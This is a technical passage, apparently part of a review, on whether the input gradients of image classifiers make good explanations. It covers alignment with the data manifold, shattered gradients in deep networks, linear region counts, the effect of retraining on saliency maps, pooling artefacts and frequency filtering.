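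In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) used a different kind of test on ResNet18 classifiers, adding noise to CIFAR10 images and observing the output. In classifiers with little or no robust training (training that penalises changes in the output when the input changes slightly), off-manifold noise changed the output more than noise along the manifold did.

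The strength of this result depends on the relative lengths of the tangent and normal noise. The paper's definition splits one random vector into tangent and normal parts, and with 144 tangent directions the normal part is typically about 4.5 times as long. If the experiment used these parts as noise, the result only confirms that most of the gradient's length is normal. If both kinds of noise had the same length, the gradient would be less aligned with the tangent directions than a random vector is, which would contradict the earlier CIFAR10 result. The description of the experiment mentions a fixed perturbation size but doesn't make clear which kind of noise was used.

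### Alignment during training

Bordt and colleagues also measured the tangent fraction on MNIST32 throughout training. It started at the chance level, as expected from random weights, and rose quickly during the first steps. It then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely, so the gradients were not best aligned when the predictions were most accurate. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to fool the network, avoided this fall and gave a mean fraction of 0.68.

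We would expect the early rise if the normal weights kept their random initial values. But then the tangent fraction would keep rising as the learned weights grew. Its later fall means that the normal component grew relative to the tangent one, so leftover initial noise can't be the whole explanation. The MNIST32 manifold is curved and the network was trained with Adam. Either of these allows training to change the normal component, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

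Alignment also rose above chance when the network was trained on random labels. A network can only memorise such labels, so its gradients must have come to reflect the structure of the images without meaningful labels.

### Do people prefer aligned attributions?

Bordt and colleagues proposed that attributions are more structured and explanatory the better they align with the manifold. They split the attributions for MNIST32 into components tangent and normal to the manifold. The tangent components formed recognisable strokes, while the normal components looked like scattered spots. For some images of a 3, the tangent component was negative where extra strokes would turn the digit into an 8.

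Thirty students, most with no machine learning experience, then compared pairs of pictures. In the CIFAR10 task, they chose the picture that better highlighted the object. In the two MNIST32 tasks, they chose the more structured picture. They could also answer that the two were similar.

| Comparison | Chose the more aligned picture | Chose the less aligned picture | Similar | Mean tangent fractions |
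|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10: Input × Gradient and the raw gradient | 217 of 300 | 36 | 47 | 0.43 and 0.27 |
| MNIST32: tangent and normal components | 580 of 600 | 0 | 20 | 1 and 0 |
| MNIST32: two attributions for the same image | 315 of 600 | 143 | 142 | 0.38 and 0.32 |

The second comparison has the most one-sided result but is the least informative about networks. Any vector projected onto the tangent space of a digit manifold looks like part of a digit, even if no network produced it. The instructions also illustrated "unstructured" with randomly placed red and blue dots, and the normal components look roughly like that.

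In the CIFAR10 comparison, multiplying by the input again gives Input × Gradient an advantage that doesn't depend on the network, because the object's outline can show through even if the gradient is noisy. The 300 answers also came from only 15 image pairs. The third comparison still concerns how structured the pictures look, but it is better evidence because the students preferred the more aligned attribution by about two to one, even though the average fractions differed by only 0.06.

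A picture can highlight an object clearly even if the classifier relied on the background. To test whether people understood the classifier, the study would have needed questions about it, such as how it would respond to an altered image. In the 2023 workshop version of the paper, Bordt and colleagues claim more narrowly that alignment makes attributions "perceptually-aligned", meaning that people can see meaningful structure in them. They explicitly do not claim that the gradients of existing models are good explanations.

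### Necessary but not sufficient

Bordt and colleagues regard alignment as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation. A vector drawn at random from the tangent space has a tangent fraction of 1 and looks structured, but contains no information about the classifier. It would stay the same if we replaced all the network's weights with random numbers, so it fails a common sanity check for explanations.

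They found a similar problem in a benchmark called remove and retrain, which deletes the pixels that an attribution ranks highest, trains a new network on the altered images and measures how much accuracy drops. They ranked the pixels of MNIST32 images by how closely a change in each pixel alone follows the tangent space. This ranking did better than every attribution they tested, although it did not use the classifier. It works because almost everything that varies in a digit image helps to identify the digit. They point out that the ranking would fail for images that also contain irrelevant objects.

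For such images, Srinivas and colleagues distinguish the data manifold from a "signal manifold", which includes only variation relevant to the label. Moving a cloud behind a bird produces another realistic photograph, so the change is tangent to the data manifold, but it shouldn't affect which species a classifier predicts. An attribution that highlighted the cloud could align perfectly with the data manifold and still be useless for explaining a classifier that ignores the sky.

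One can also raise the tangent fraction without learning anything more about the network. Simpson and colleagues searched for the baseline input that made each Integrated Gradients attribution as tangent as possible. In three examples, the tangent share of the squared length was at most 0.24 with an all-zero baseline and above 0.91 with the chosen baseline, for the same classifier and image.

Whether the gradient needs to align with the data manifold depends on the purpose of the explanation. On the cube-edge curve from the previous section, the gradient identifies the deciding feature even at inputs where it is normal to the manifold. Under the criterion of Bordt and colleagues, it does not explain the predictions for those inputs. They exclude normal attributions even where the model responds strongly to them because, they argue, people can't make sense of changes that lead to unrealistic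 images. Their criterion concerns what people can understand, so a gradient can fail it and still accurately describe what the network computes.

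## What are shattered gradients, and why does depth cause them?

The manifold argument concerns the gradient at a single input, while shattering concerns how gradients at different inputs relate to one another. Shattering gets worse with depth. Balduzzi and colleagues discovered it while investigating why very deep networks train so much better with skip connections than without them. The difference remains even when both kinds of network start from well-scaled random weights and use batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values to mean 0 and variance 1 across a batch of inputs.

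"The Shattered Gradients Problem" argues that gradients at different inputs are almost unrelated in a deep network without skip connections. Training averages gradients over a batch, so unrelated gradients mostly cancel. The paper's analysis covers only networks at initialization, when the weights are still random.

### A network with one input

To show the effect, Balduzzi and colleagues built networks with one input, one output, and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. A linear network would have the same derivative at all 256 points.

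With one hidden layer, the function is

f(x) = w₁ · ReLU(x − b₁) + … + w₂₀₀ · ReLU(x − b₂₀₀),

where the weights wᵢ and the thresholds bᵢ are random. Unit i is active when x is above bᵢ, so the derivative at x is the sum of the weights of all units whose thresholds lie below x. As x rises, it passes one threshold after another, and each adds a random number to the derivative. The derivative therefore follows a random walk, also known as brown noise.

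Neighbouring values of a random walk are close because they share most of their terms. Suppose that 100 units are active at one input and 121 at a larger one. The derivative at the larger input contains the same 100 weights as the derivative at the smaller one, plus 21 new ones, so the correlation between the two derivatives is 100/√(100 · 121), or about 0.91.

With 24 layers, the plot looks like white noise, so the derivative at one grid point gives no information about the derivative at the next, not even its sign. Gradients are shattered when depth has reduced the correlation between gradients at different inputs to this level. A 50-layer residual network fell between the two extremes, with visibly more structure than a plain network of the same depth.

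### Size and correlation are separate problems

Shattering changes the pattern of the gradient across the input features, whereas vanishing and exploding gradients are problems of size. If each layer multiplies the gradient's length by 0.9, only 0.5 per cent of it remains after 50 layers. If each layer multiplies it by 1.1, the gradient becomes 117 times as long. Vanishing and exploding gradients cause trouble in training but do little harm to a saliency map, because multiplying every derivative by the same number leaves the relative importance of the features unchanged.

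To keep gradients from vanishing or exploding in ReLU networks, practitioners usually draw the initial weights with variance 2/N, where N is the number of units per layer. This keeps the typical length of the gradient constant at any depth, but doesn't stop gradients from shattering. Batch normalization doesn't solve both problems either. Yang, Pennington and colleagues proved in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) that it makes gradients explode at initialization in wide plain networks. With ReLU units and large batches, the squared length of the gradient grows by a factor of about 1.47 per layer, and no choice of weight variance prevents this.

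### Counting paths

The main result of Balduzzi and colleagues can be derived by counting paths. The derivative for an input feature is a sum over all active paths from that feature to the output, where each path contributes the product of its weights. The derivation uses a network with L layers of N units each, whose weights are independent and random with mean 0 and variance 2/N.

A path through L layers multiplies L weights, so its product has mean 0 and variance (2/N)ᴸ. Two different paths differ in at least one weight, which is as likely to be positive as negative, so their products are uncorrelated. The variance of the derivative is therefore the number of active paths times (2/N)ᴸ. The covariance between the derivatives at two inputs is the number of paths active for both inputs times (2/N)ᴸ, because no other path appears in both sums.

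Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half the units in each layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both. This would happen if every unit tossed a fair coin separately for each input. The count then gives

variance = (N/2)ᴸ · (2/N)ᴸ = 1,

covariance = (N/4)ᴸ · (2/N)ᴸ = 1/2ᴸ.

For example, two layers of four units contain 16 paths. Four are active for the first input and four for the second, including one that is active for both. Each path has variance (2/4)² = 1/4, so the variance of each derivative is 4 · 1/4 = 1 and their covariance is 1/4.

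Since the variance is 1, the correlation is also 1/2ᴸ. Each additional layer leaves the typical size of the derivative unchanged but halves the covariance between its values at the two inputs. After ten layers the correlation is about 0.001. The same calculation applies to every input feature, so for an input with many features, the cosine of the angle between the two gradient vectors is also about 0.001, which makes them almost perpendicular.

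The derivation takes a shortcut by treating the pattern of active units as fixed while averaging over the weights, even though the weights determine which units are active. Yang and colleagues make the equivalent assumption that the backward pass uses a fresh set of random weights. *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that researchers first used this as an approximation and later proved that it gives the exact covariance in infinitely wide networks. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proves a version for ReLU networks of large but finite width, with the same layer-by-layer product. The shortcut is therefore sound for wide networks, but the assumption that a quarter of the units are active for both inputs is more questionable.

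### Skip connections

In a layer with a skip connection, a path can either pass through the residual branch, which applies the weights and the ReLU, or skip it. For the variance, the skip contributes 1 and the branch contributes 1, so each layer multiplies the variance by 2. For the covariance, the skip again contributes 1, because it is open for every input, but the branch contributes only 1/2. Each layer therefore multiplies the covariance by 3/2, and the correlation is

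(3/2)ᴸ / 2ᴸ = (3/4)ᴸ.

At ten layers the correlation is 0.056 for the residual network, compared with 0.001 for the plain one. The correlation still decays exponentially, and it falls to any given value in a residual network after only about 2.4 times as many layers as in a plain one. In *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, De and Smith (2020) quote a fairly similar figure from earlier work, in which skip connections alone roughly doubled the depth at which a network could still learn.

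The variance of 2ᴸ also means that the gradients explode. Dividing each layer's output by √2 brings the variance back to 1 but leaves the correlation at (3/4)ᴸ, because it scales the variance and the covariance equally. De and Smith trained networks with this scaling on CIFAR10. Although the signals stayed at a stable size, accuracy fell from 92.4 per cent with 16 layers to 88.9 per cent with 100, and with 1,000 layers the network learned nothing. With batch normalization instead, accuracy stayed between 93.5 and 94.7 per cent at all three depths.

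### Batch normalization and rescaling

Batch normalization helps residual networks because it gradually reduces the influence of the branches. It rescales the input of each branch, so every branch adds about 1 to the variance of the values on the skip path. After l layers that variance is about l, so the next branch increases it by only a fraction 1/l. Layer l therefore multiplies the variance of the gradient by 1 + 1/l and the covariance by 1 + 1/(2l). Over L layers, the gradient's variance grows to L and the covariance to roughly √L, so the correlation is about 1/√L. In untrained networks, De and Smith confirmed that the variance on the skip path grows in proportion to depth.

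Designers of residual networks sometimes also multiply each branch by a constant β between 0.1 and 0.3. The variance then becomes 1 + β²(L − 1), and Balduzzi and colleagues give the correlation as about 1/(β√L). This approximation holds only when β√L is large. For β = 0.1, it gives a correlation of 1 at 100 layers, which would mean identical gradients, and impossible values above 1 at fewer layers. The correlation of 0.7 that they report for β = 0.1 and 100 layers comes from the exact product in their appendix, which gives a covariance of 1.41 and a variance of 1.99. For small β, 1/√(1 + β²(L − 1)) is a good approximation at any depth.

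The table compares the correlations at two depths, using the exact products and assuming throughout that a quarter of the units are active for both inputs.

| Network | 10 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.001 | less than 10⁻³⁰ |
| Skip connections | 0.056 | 3 · 10⁻¹³ |
| Skip connections and batch normalization | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Skip connections, batch normalization and β = 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

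Shrinking the branches further as the network gets deeper can stop the decay in correlation. Balduzzi and colleagues consider a network of L layers, each of which adds √(1 − 1/L) times its input to √(1/L) times the branch. The correlation is then (1 − 1/(2L))ᴸ, which approaches 1/√e, or about 0.61, as L grows. However, each layer changes its input less in deeper networks.

De and Smith trained networks close to this design, with no normalization and each branch multiplied by 1/√d, where d is the number of branches. Path counting again predicts a correlation of about 0.61 between gradients, though De and Smith did not measure it. The networks reached 94.2 per cent accuracy with both 100 and 1,000 layers, which De and Smith attribute to each layer starting out close to copying its input. Weak branches cause both this near-copying and the correlated gradients, so the experiment is consistent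 with the shattering account but can't distinguish it from De and Smith's explanation.

### What happens to nearby inputs?

The objection to gradient explanations concerns pairs of similar inputs, so the assumption about active units matters a lot. Two similar images should activate mostly the same units, so more than a quarter of all units should be active for both.

Cho and Saul (2009), in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, calculated the shared proportion for random weights. A unit without a bias is active when its weight vector lies within 90 degrees of the input. In the plane that contains both inputs, the weight vector is equally likely to point in any direction. The directions that activate the unit for each input form a half-circle. If the angle between the inputs is θ, the two half-circles overlap in an arc of π − θ out of a full circle of 2π. The share of units active for both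 inputs is therefore (1 − θ/π)/2. Multiplying by N units and by the weight variance 2/N gives the factor by which a layer changes the covariance of the gradients:

1 − θ/π.

Each layer multiplies the correlation by a factor that is 1 for identical inputs, 1/2 for perpendicular inputs and 0 for opposite ones. The rate of 1/2ᴸ thus applies to pairs whose representations (the vectors of values that a layer receives) are perpendicular in every layer. If the angle stayed at 10 degrees, each layer would multiply the correlation by 0.944, and ten layers would leave 0.56 of it.

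Even small differences between inputs reduce the correlation between their gradients more than one might expect. At an angle of 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees, the cosine similarity of the two inputs is 0.995, only 0.5 per cent below its maximum, but a single layer reduces the gradient correlation by 3.2 per cent. Halving the angle cuts the loss of cosine similarity to a quarter, but the loss of gradient correlation only to a half. Cho and Saul (2011), in *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification*, trace this linear decline to a lack of smoothness in the function 1 − θ/π at θ = 0. The jump in a ReLU unit's derivative at its threshold causes this lack of smoothness.

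The angle also changes from layer to layer. In a wide plain network without biases or normalization, the formula of Cho and Saul for the next angle θ′ is

cos θ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π.

ReLU units never output negative values, so the representations of different inputs end up pointing in broadly similar directions. Two inputs that start 90 degrees apart are 71 degrees apart after one layer and 60 after two. By the tenth layer the angle is 31 degrees and the factor has risen from 0.50 to 0.83. Multiplying the ten factors gives a correlation of 0.034, more than thirty times the 0.001 expected under the original assumption.

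The discrepancy becomes much larger at greater depth. *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) proved that 1 − cos θ approaches 9π²/(2l²) after l layers. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) gives the same rate. The angle is then about 3π/l and the factor about 1 − 3/l, so the product of the factors falls roughly as 1/L³ rather than exponentially. For inputs that start at a right angle, this leaves a correlation of about 0.0001 at 100 layers, whereas 1/2ᴸ gives less than 10⁻³⁰.

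For two inputs that start 5.7 degrees apart, the same calculation gives a gradient correlation of 0.73 with 10 layers and 0.27 with 50, even though the angle between their representations shrinks to less than 4 degrees. This mismatch would trouble someone comparing saliency maps, although the gradients are far from white noise.

Real networks have limited width, which makes the angles shrink faster. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, found that a layer of n units multiplies a small angle by an additional factor of about 1 − 1/n. At a width of 256, this shrinks the angle by another 18 per cent over 50 layers. They confirmed their predictions for the angle in simulations of 5,000 random networks. If the factor 1 − θ/π still applies at such widths, gradients should shatter slightly less in narrow plain networks than in wide ones.

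Batch normalization has the opposite effect on the angles because it subtracts the average that the representations share. Yang and colleagues show that in deep plain networks with batch normalization, the representations of all the inputs in a batch approach the same angle to one another. After the average is subtracted, this angle is almost a right angle, about 91 degrees for a batch of 64. If the network is deep enough, even the representations of two nearly identical inputs reach this angle, and from then on the factor is about 1/2.

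Balduzzi and colleagues' measurements of untrained networks are consistent with this explanation. With batch normalization, an average of a quarter of the units were active for both inputs in a pair. Without it, the proportion rose with depth, and by layer 50 most units were active for either every input or none. The 24-layer network that produced white noise also subtracted the mean of each unit's values.

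Batch normalization therefore worsens shattering in plain networks and reduces it in residual ones. The rate of 1/2ᴸ applies to deep plain networks with batch normalization, and Yang and colleagues found that very deep networks of this kind can't be trained from commonly used initial weights. So someone explaining a working network's predictions is unlikely to encounter the theory's worst case.

### The test on real images

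Balduzzi and colleagues checked their results on convolutional networks with 2, 4, 10, 24 and 50 layers, using CIFAR10 photographs. Both the plain and the residual networks had batch normalization, and the residual ones also had a skip connection for every two convolutional layers and β = 0.1. For each network, they computed the gradient at each of the 256 images in a batch.

With two layers, groups of images had visibly similar gradients in both architectures. As layers were added, this structure soon disappeared in the plain network but was still apparent at 50 layers in the residual network.

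To quantify this, they measured the effective rank of the input gradients, which indicates how many independent directions a set of vectors occupies. It would be 1 if all 256 gradients were parallel, and 256 if they were perpendicular to each other and equally long. The effective rank, relative to its value for random noise, grew much faster with depth in the plain networks. The average gradient over a batch also shrank faster in those networks, as expected if the individual gradients increasingly cancelled.

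The experiment shows that the difference between plain and residual networks isn't an artefact of fully connected layers or artificial inputs. It is less informative about explanations because the networks were untrained. The images in a batch were also random photographs of different things, not slightly altered versions of one photograph, so their gradients may have differed for good reason.

### Starting from a linear network

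If shattering makes deep plain networks hard to train, then removing it should make them trainable without skip connections. Balduzzi and colleagues tested this with an initialization they call "looks linear". Each layer passes on both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the next layer starts with weights W for the first and −W for the second. Since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, the result is

W · ReLU(x) − W · ReLU(−x) = Wx.

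The whole network therefore starts as a linear function with the same gradient at every input. Training soon changes the two sets of weights differently, and the network becomes nonlinear.

They trained narrow networks of up to 198 layers on CIFAR10, ten for each setting. Ordinary plain networks got worse with depth, and at 198 layers they fell below the 40 per cent accuracy of a linear classifier. Networks with the doubled ReLU but ordinary initial weights also got worse with depth. Plain networks that started out linear performed about as well as residual networks.

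The doubled ReLU alone was therefore not what helped.

Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that shattering is a large part of why deep plain networks are hard to train. But the "looks linear" networks in their comparison also started with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths and angles, while the others started with ordinary random weights. Orthogonal weights are known to help very deep linear networks train, so they may account for some of the benefit.

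Later work supports the broader idea that the initial relations between inputs matter for training. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) describes a method that controls how similarities between inputs change from layer to layer at initialization. With this method and a more sophisticated optimizer than gradient descent, networks without skip connections trained on ImageNet about as fast as standard residual networks, but were slightly less accurate. Researchers still cite shattering as a reason for using skip connections, as in *Accelerated Training through Iterative Gradient Propagation Along the Residual Path* (2025).

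None of these experiments measured whether gradients remain shattered once a network is trained. We can't infer this from the path count, because it assumes independent weights with mean 0, which make the products of different paths uncorrelated. Training adjusts all the weights to the same data, so different paths can reinforce one another, and two inputs can have similar gradients even if they share few active paths. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training.

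## Are the gradients of trained networks shattered?

The 1/2ᴸ result applies to networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training. Work on explanation methods nevertheless often treats shattered gradients as a property of trained networks. Samek and colleagues list the effect among the main difficulties of explaining deep networks, and conclude that an explanation based on the gradient would also be noisy. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) likewise says that a small change to the input can alter the gradient erratically even though the image looks the same and keeps its class.

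Samek and colleagues offer evidence from a trained network. They gave VGG-16, an image classifier without skip connections, consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself. This is the right kind of comparison, but it covers one clip and doesn't include a correlation between gradients. The frames also differ by more than imperceptible noise. When a barbell moves by a few pixels, even a noise-free gradient should move with it, so the derivative at a fixed pixel may change abruptly.

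They also argue that the number of jumps in a ReLU network's gradient grows exponentially with depth in the worst case. Each jump happens at the border between two linear regions, so we can test this argument by counting regions.

### How many linear regions does a network have?

*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) describes an extreme case, a sawtooth function with 2ⁿ teeth that a ReLU network can compute with only 3n + 4 units. With n = 20, 64 units produce more than a million teeth. But the function depends on precise weights, and adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases destroyed most of this structure.

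For networks with random weights, Hanin and Rolnick prove that the average number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the number of units times the segment's length. A border occurs wherever the value entering a unit crosses that unit's threshold. If this value changes at a moderate rate along the line, it crosses a random threshold only a few times, so each unit adds a roughly constant number of borders, whichever layer it is in. For a network with three hidden layers of 64 units, the simplest upper bound is 2¹⁹² regions along a line, but the typical number in their experiments would be about 192.

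They also counted regions during training, along lines through the all-zero input and a random training image. The networks were fully connected and reached between 95 and 98 per cent test accuracy on MNIST. The count started at about one region per unit, fell slightly early in training, then rose again, and always stayed within a small factor of its initial value. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), they found the same for two-dimensional slices of the input space, where the count starts at about half the square of the number of units. Even networks that had to memorise random data, where extra regions would help, didn't develop many more.

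Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, reproduced an earlier finding that the number of regions near the training points drops sharply when training continues long after the network has fitted its data. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) reports that the regions are much denser near the decision boundary than far from it. Gradients may therefore be less stable for inputs that are hard for the network to classify.

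These counts refute the argument from the exponential worst case, at least for networks of this kind. They don't show that gradients are stable, because a gradient with few jumps can still have large ones. For example, |x| has only two linear regions, but its derivative jumps from −1 to 1 at the border between them.

Borders can also be very close to an image. In the MNIST networks, the average distance to the nearest border, multiplied by the number of units, was between 0.4 and 1.5. For 192 units, that is a distance of 0.002 to 0.008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing each of the 784 pixels by a single grey level (1/255) moves an image by 0.11, so an invisible change in a suitable direction can easily cross a border.

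In a wide network with random weights, crossing a single border changes the gradient little. If a layer has 100 active units and one of them switches off, the gradient loses 1 per cent of its active paths, and its correlation with the previous gradient is still 0.995. The white noise that Balduzzi and colleagues observed therefore looks surprising. They evaluated a 24-layer network with 4,800 hidden units at 256 points. One border per unit would put about 19 borders between neighbouring points, which would leave a correlation of about 0.91.

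The likely explanation is that their network violated the assumption of moderate slopes. It subtracted the mean of each unit's values, which makes the remaining differences between inputs larger relative to the overall spread. At the growth rate Yang and colleagues found for batch normalization, slopes would become about 100 times as steep over 24 layers. Units in the last layers would then cross their thresholds far more often. So the linear count and the white noise come from different kinds of network, and neither result covers a trained residual network with batch normalization.

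### Comparing gradients at neighbouring inputs

A more direct test compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at a slightly altered copy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, did this for ResNet-18, a residual network, on CIFAR10. They added random noise of at most 8/255 to every colour value and computed the cosine of the angle between the two gradients of the loss. They call the average cosine "gradient alignment", which is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and about 0 if they are almost perpendicular.

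Before training, the alignment was 0.85, so this residual network's gradients were far from shattered at such small distances, even with random weights. This fits the earlier calculation that a layer preserves most of the correlation when two inputs are close together.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then trained the network with a fast form of adversarial training, which alters each training image in a single step based on the signs of the loss gradient. The alignment reached 0.95, but around epoch 23 it fell to 0.05 within one epoch. At the same time, accuracy against a stronger attack, which takes many small steps, fell from 40.1 per cent to zero, while accuracy against the single-step attack rose from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent. The loss now curved so sharply around each image that a single gradient no longer showed which changes would increase it most.

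Training can therefore shatter gradients as well as make them more similar, even in networks with skip connections. However, this training method is unusual, and for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 the paper shows only a curve, without stating a value. The measure also uses the gradient of the loss, which combines the gradients of the logits. Adding noise can change the proportions in which they are combined, so the gradient of a single logit may be more stable. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, still describes the same measure. Applying the measure to the logits of ordinary classifiers would test the claim about explanations much more directly than counting regions.

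A smaller experiment by Andriushchenko and Flammarion shows how a few units can cause large jumps. They applied the same training to a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, and its gradient alignment collapsed too. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies differences between neighbouring pixels and so amplifies noise. On clean images, most units that used this filter were inactive, but slight noise activated nearly half of them. These units had such large weights that they dominated the gradient. Setting the filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The network had only one hidden layer, so depth can't explain the collapse.

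### Training the same network again

Even if a network's gradient is stable around an image, another network with the same architecture and accuracy can have a different gradient there. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained 30 ResNet18 networks on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, starting each network from different random weights. Their validation accuracy ranged from 87.4 to 89.1 per cent.

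For each image, Woerl and colleagues computed the mean and standard deviation of the 30 logit gradients at every pixel. They divided the length of the vector of means by the length of the vector of standard deviations. This signal-to-noise ratio averaged 0.59, so the variation between networks was about 70 per cent larger than the mean gradient. Across three architectures and two datasets, the ratio ranged from 0.44 to 0.59.

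If the gradients had nothing in common, the mean of 30 of them would still give a ratio of about 1/√30, or 0.18, by chance. The ratios of 0.44 and 0.59 are higher, so the networks share some signal. After correcting for chance, these ratios correspond to an average cosine of about 0.14 and 0.24 between the gradients of two networks. Retraining a network would change most of its saliency map.

Random initial weights that remain after training in directions normal to the data would cause this kind of disagreement, but they can't be the only cause. When Woerl and colleagues started all the networks from the same weights and varied only the random choices made during training, such as the order of the images, the ratio rose from 0.69 to just 0.83.

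They also varied the architecture, using small networks trained on pictures of clothing. Agreement was higher in wider networks and lower in deeper ones, and adding ReLU units or max-pooling reduced it considerably. The effect of depth here resembles its effect on shattering, but low agreement doesn't seem to require abrupt jumps in the gradient. VGG19 with a smooth activation function had a ratio of 0.585 on Imagenette, almost the same as ResNet18 with ReLU units. Skip connections didn't consistently help either. ResNet101, which also has them but is much deeper than ResNet18, had a ratio of only 0.44 on the same images.

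These results don't show that a gradient misdescribes its network. LIME doesn't use gradients; it fits a simple model to a network's outputs for altered copies of an image. It also gave different explanations for different networks, with ratios between 0.61 and 1.00. Some of these differences come from LIME's random sampling, but networks with similar accuracy probably also rely on partly different features.

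The disagreement matters most to people who use a saliency map to learn about the data, for example to find out which features of a tissue sample predict a patient's response to treatment. A map from a single network may depend on that network's random initialization. Woerl and colleagues suggest averaging the maps of many networks. Averaging over n networks improves the ratio by a factor of √n, so using 30 networks improves it by a factor of about 5.5 but requires training all of them.

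### Pooling and strided convolution

Some of the graininess in saliency maps comes from layers that shrink the image inside the network. A max-pooling layer outputs the largest value in each small window. In the backward pass, it sends the whole derivative to the unit that had the largest value and zero to the others. With a window of four units and a derivative of 1, the units receive 1, 0, 0 and 0, whereas average pooling would give each 0.25. If a slight change in the image makes a neighbouring unit the largest, the whole derivative moves to that unit.

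In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with Fourier analysis, which splits an image into patterns from coarse (low frequency) to fine (high frequency). In a trained ResNet50, the share of high frequencies in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling layer between the network's blocks. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, while a version with average pooling behaved clearly differently. The max-pooling layers therefore cause much of this noise, whether or not the network is trained.

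Strided convolution has a related effect. A convolution with a stride of 2 applies its filter only at every second position, so different pixels are multiplied by different weights. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give the example of a 2 × 2 filter with three weights of 1 and one of −1. If we apply it with a stride of 2 and add up the outputs, the gradient in each 2 × 2 block of the image is −1 at one pixel and 1 at the other three. The resulting checkerboard looks like noise, but it is the opposite of shattering, because the pattern is the same for every image and the gradients at different inputs are therefore perfectly correlated.

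The checkerboard may also reflect which pixels the network relies on. Herdt and colleagues replaced most strided convolutions in trained ImageNet classifiers with smoother layers that imitated them. Accuracy fell by at most 0.17 percentage points, and attributions computed in hidden layers became smoother. But their deletion score, for which lower is better, rose by 11.8 per cent on average. The deletion test removes the highest-ranked pixels first and measures how quickly the classifier's score falls. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original networks may rely on some pixels more than others because of the stride.

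### Filtering out the high frequencies

Muzellec and colleagues propose removing the high frequencies from the gradient. Their method, FORGrad, computes the gradient's Fourier transform, discards all frequencies above a cut-off and transforms the rest back into an image. They chose the cut-off separately for each network and attribution method, using 1,280 ImageNet images, and tested the result on 1,280 others.

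Their faithfulness score is the result of an insertion test minus the result of a deletion test. Insertion adds the highest-ranked pixels to an empty image first, so a good attribution should raise the network's confidence quickly. They also measured instability, the distance between the attributions for an image and for a noisy copy of it. The table shows their results for ResNet50.

| Attribution | Faithfulness before filtering | Faithfulness after filtering | Instability before filtering | Instability after filtering |
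|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

Filtering improves faithfulness substantially and takes almost no extra time. The best method without gradients scored 0.41 but needed about ten minutes for 100 images, compared with less than a second for the filtered gradient. However, Muzellec and colleagues chose the cut-off to maximise the same faithfulness score. Filtering barely changed the input gradient's result on a different test, from 0.40 to 0.39. That test removes random sets of pixels and compares the fall in the network's score with the pixels' total attribution. Muzellec and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to a bias in the test towards high frequencies.

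They also argue that the discarded part of the gradient carries no information, because the filtered gradient predicted the network's response to small input changes almost as well as the full one. That conclusion depends on which changes they tested. A smooth change to an image is perpendicular to the high-frequency part of the gradient, so testing smooth changes can't show whether the network responds to fine patterns. If it does, the filter removes information about a real sensitivity.

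### Irrelevant features that pass through the network

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, point out that nobody had rigorously tested whether discontinuous gradients cause noisy maps. They propose a simpler cause, in which a feature irrelevant to the task can still activate ReLU units in every layer and so receive a nonzero derivative in the backward pass.

To test this, they replaced a 10 × 10 patch in the upper left corner of every CIFAR10 training image with random values and trained a convolutional network on the altered images. The patch contained no information about the class, and the network's test accuracy hardly changed. Even so, its saliency maps were consistently nonzero in the patch.

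In a second experiment, they created masks that separated the object from the background in 100 correctly classified images, and switched off hidden activations in one of the two areas. Switching off activations on the object reduced the correct class's lead much more than switching off those in the background. Yet the feature maps they inspected seemed to retain both kinds of activation about equally often, though they did not measure how often.

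Kim and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can be "untruthful", but the experiment with the random patch shows only that a map can be misleading about which pixels are useful for recognising the object. The map is still correct about the network's sensitivity, because a nonzero derivative at the patch means that the network's score changes when the patch changes slightly. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image, so its first layers also respond to the patch in the corner, and later layers may not cancel the effect completely.

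This noise also differs from the normal component discussed earlier. The patch varied randomly from image to image, so changes to it lie along the data manifold. A gradient can therefore follow the manifold and still highlight something irrelevant.

### Changing the map but not the prediction

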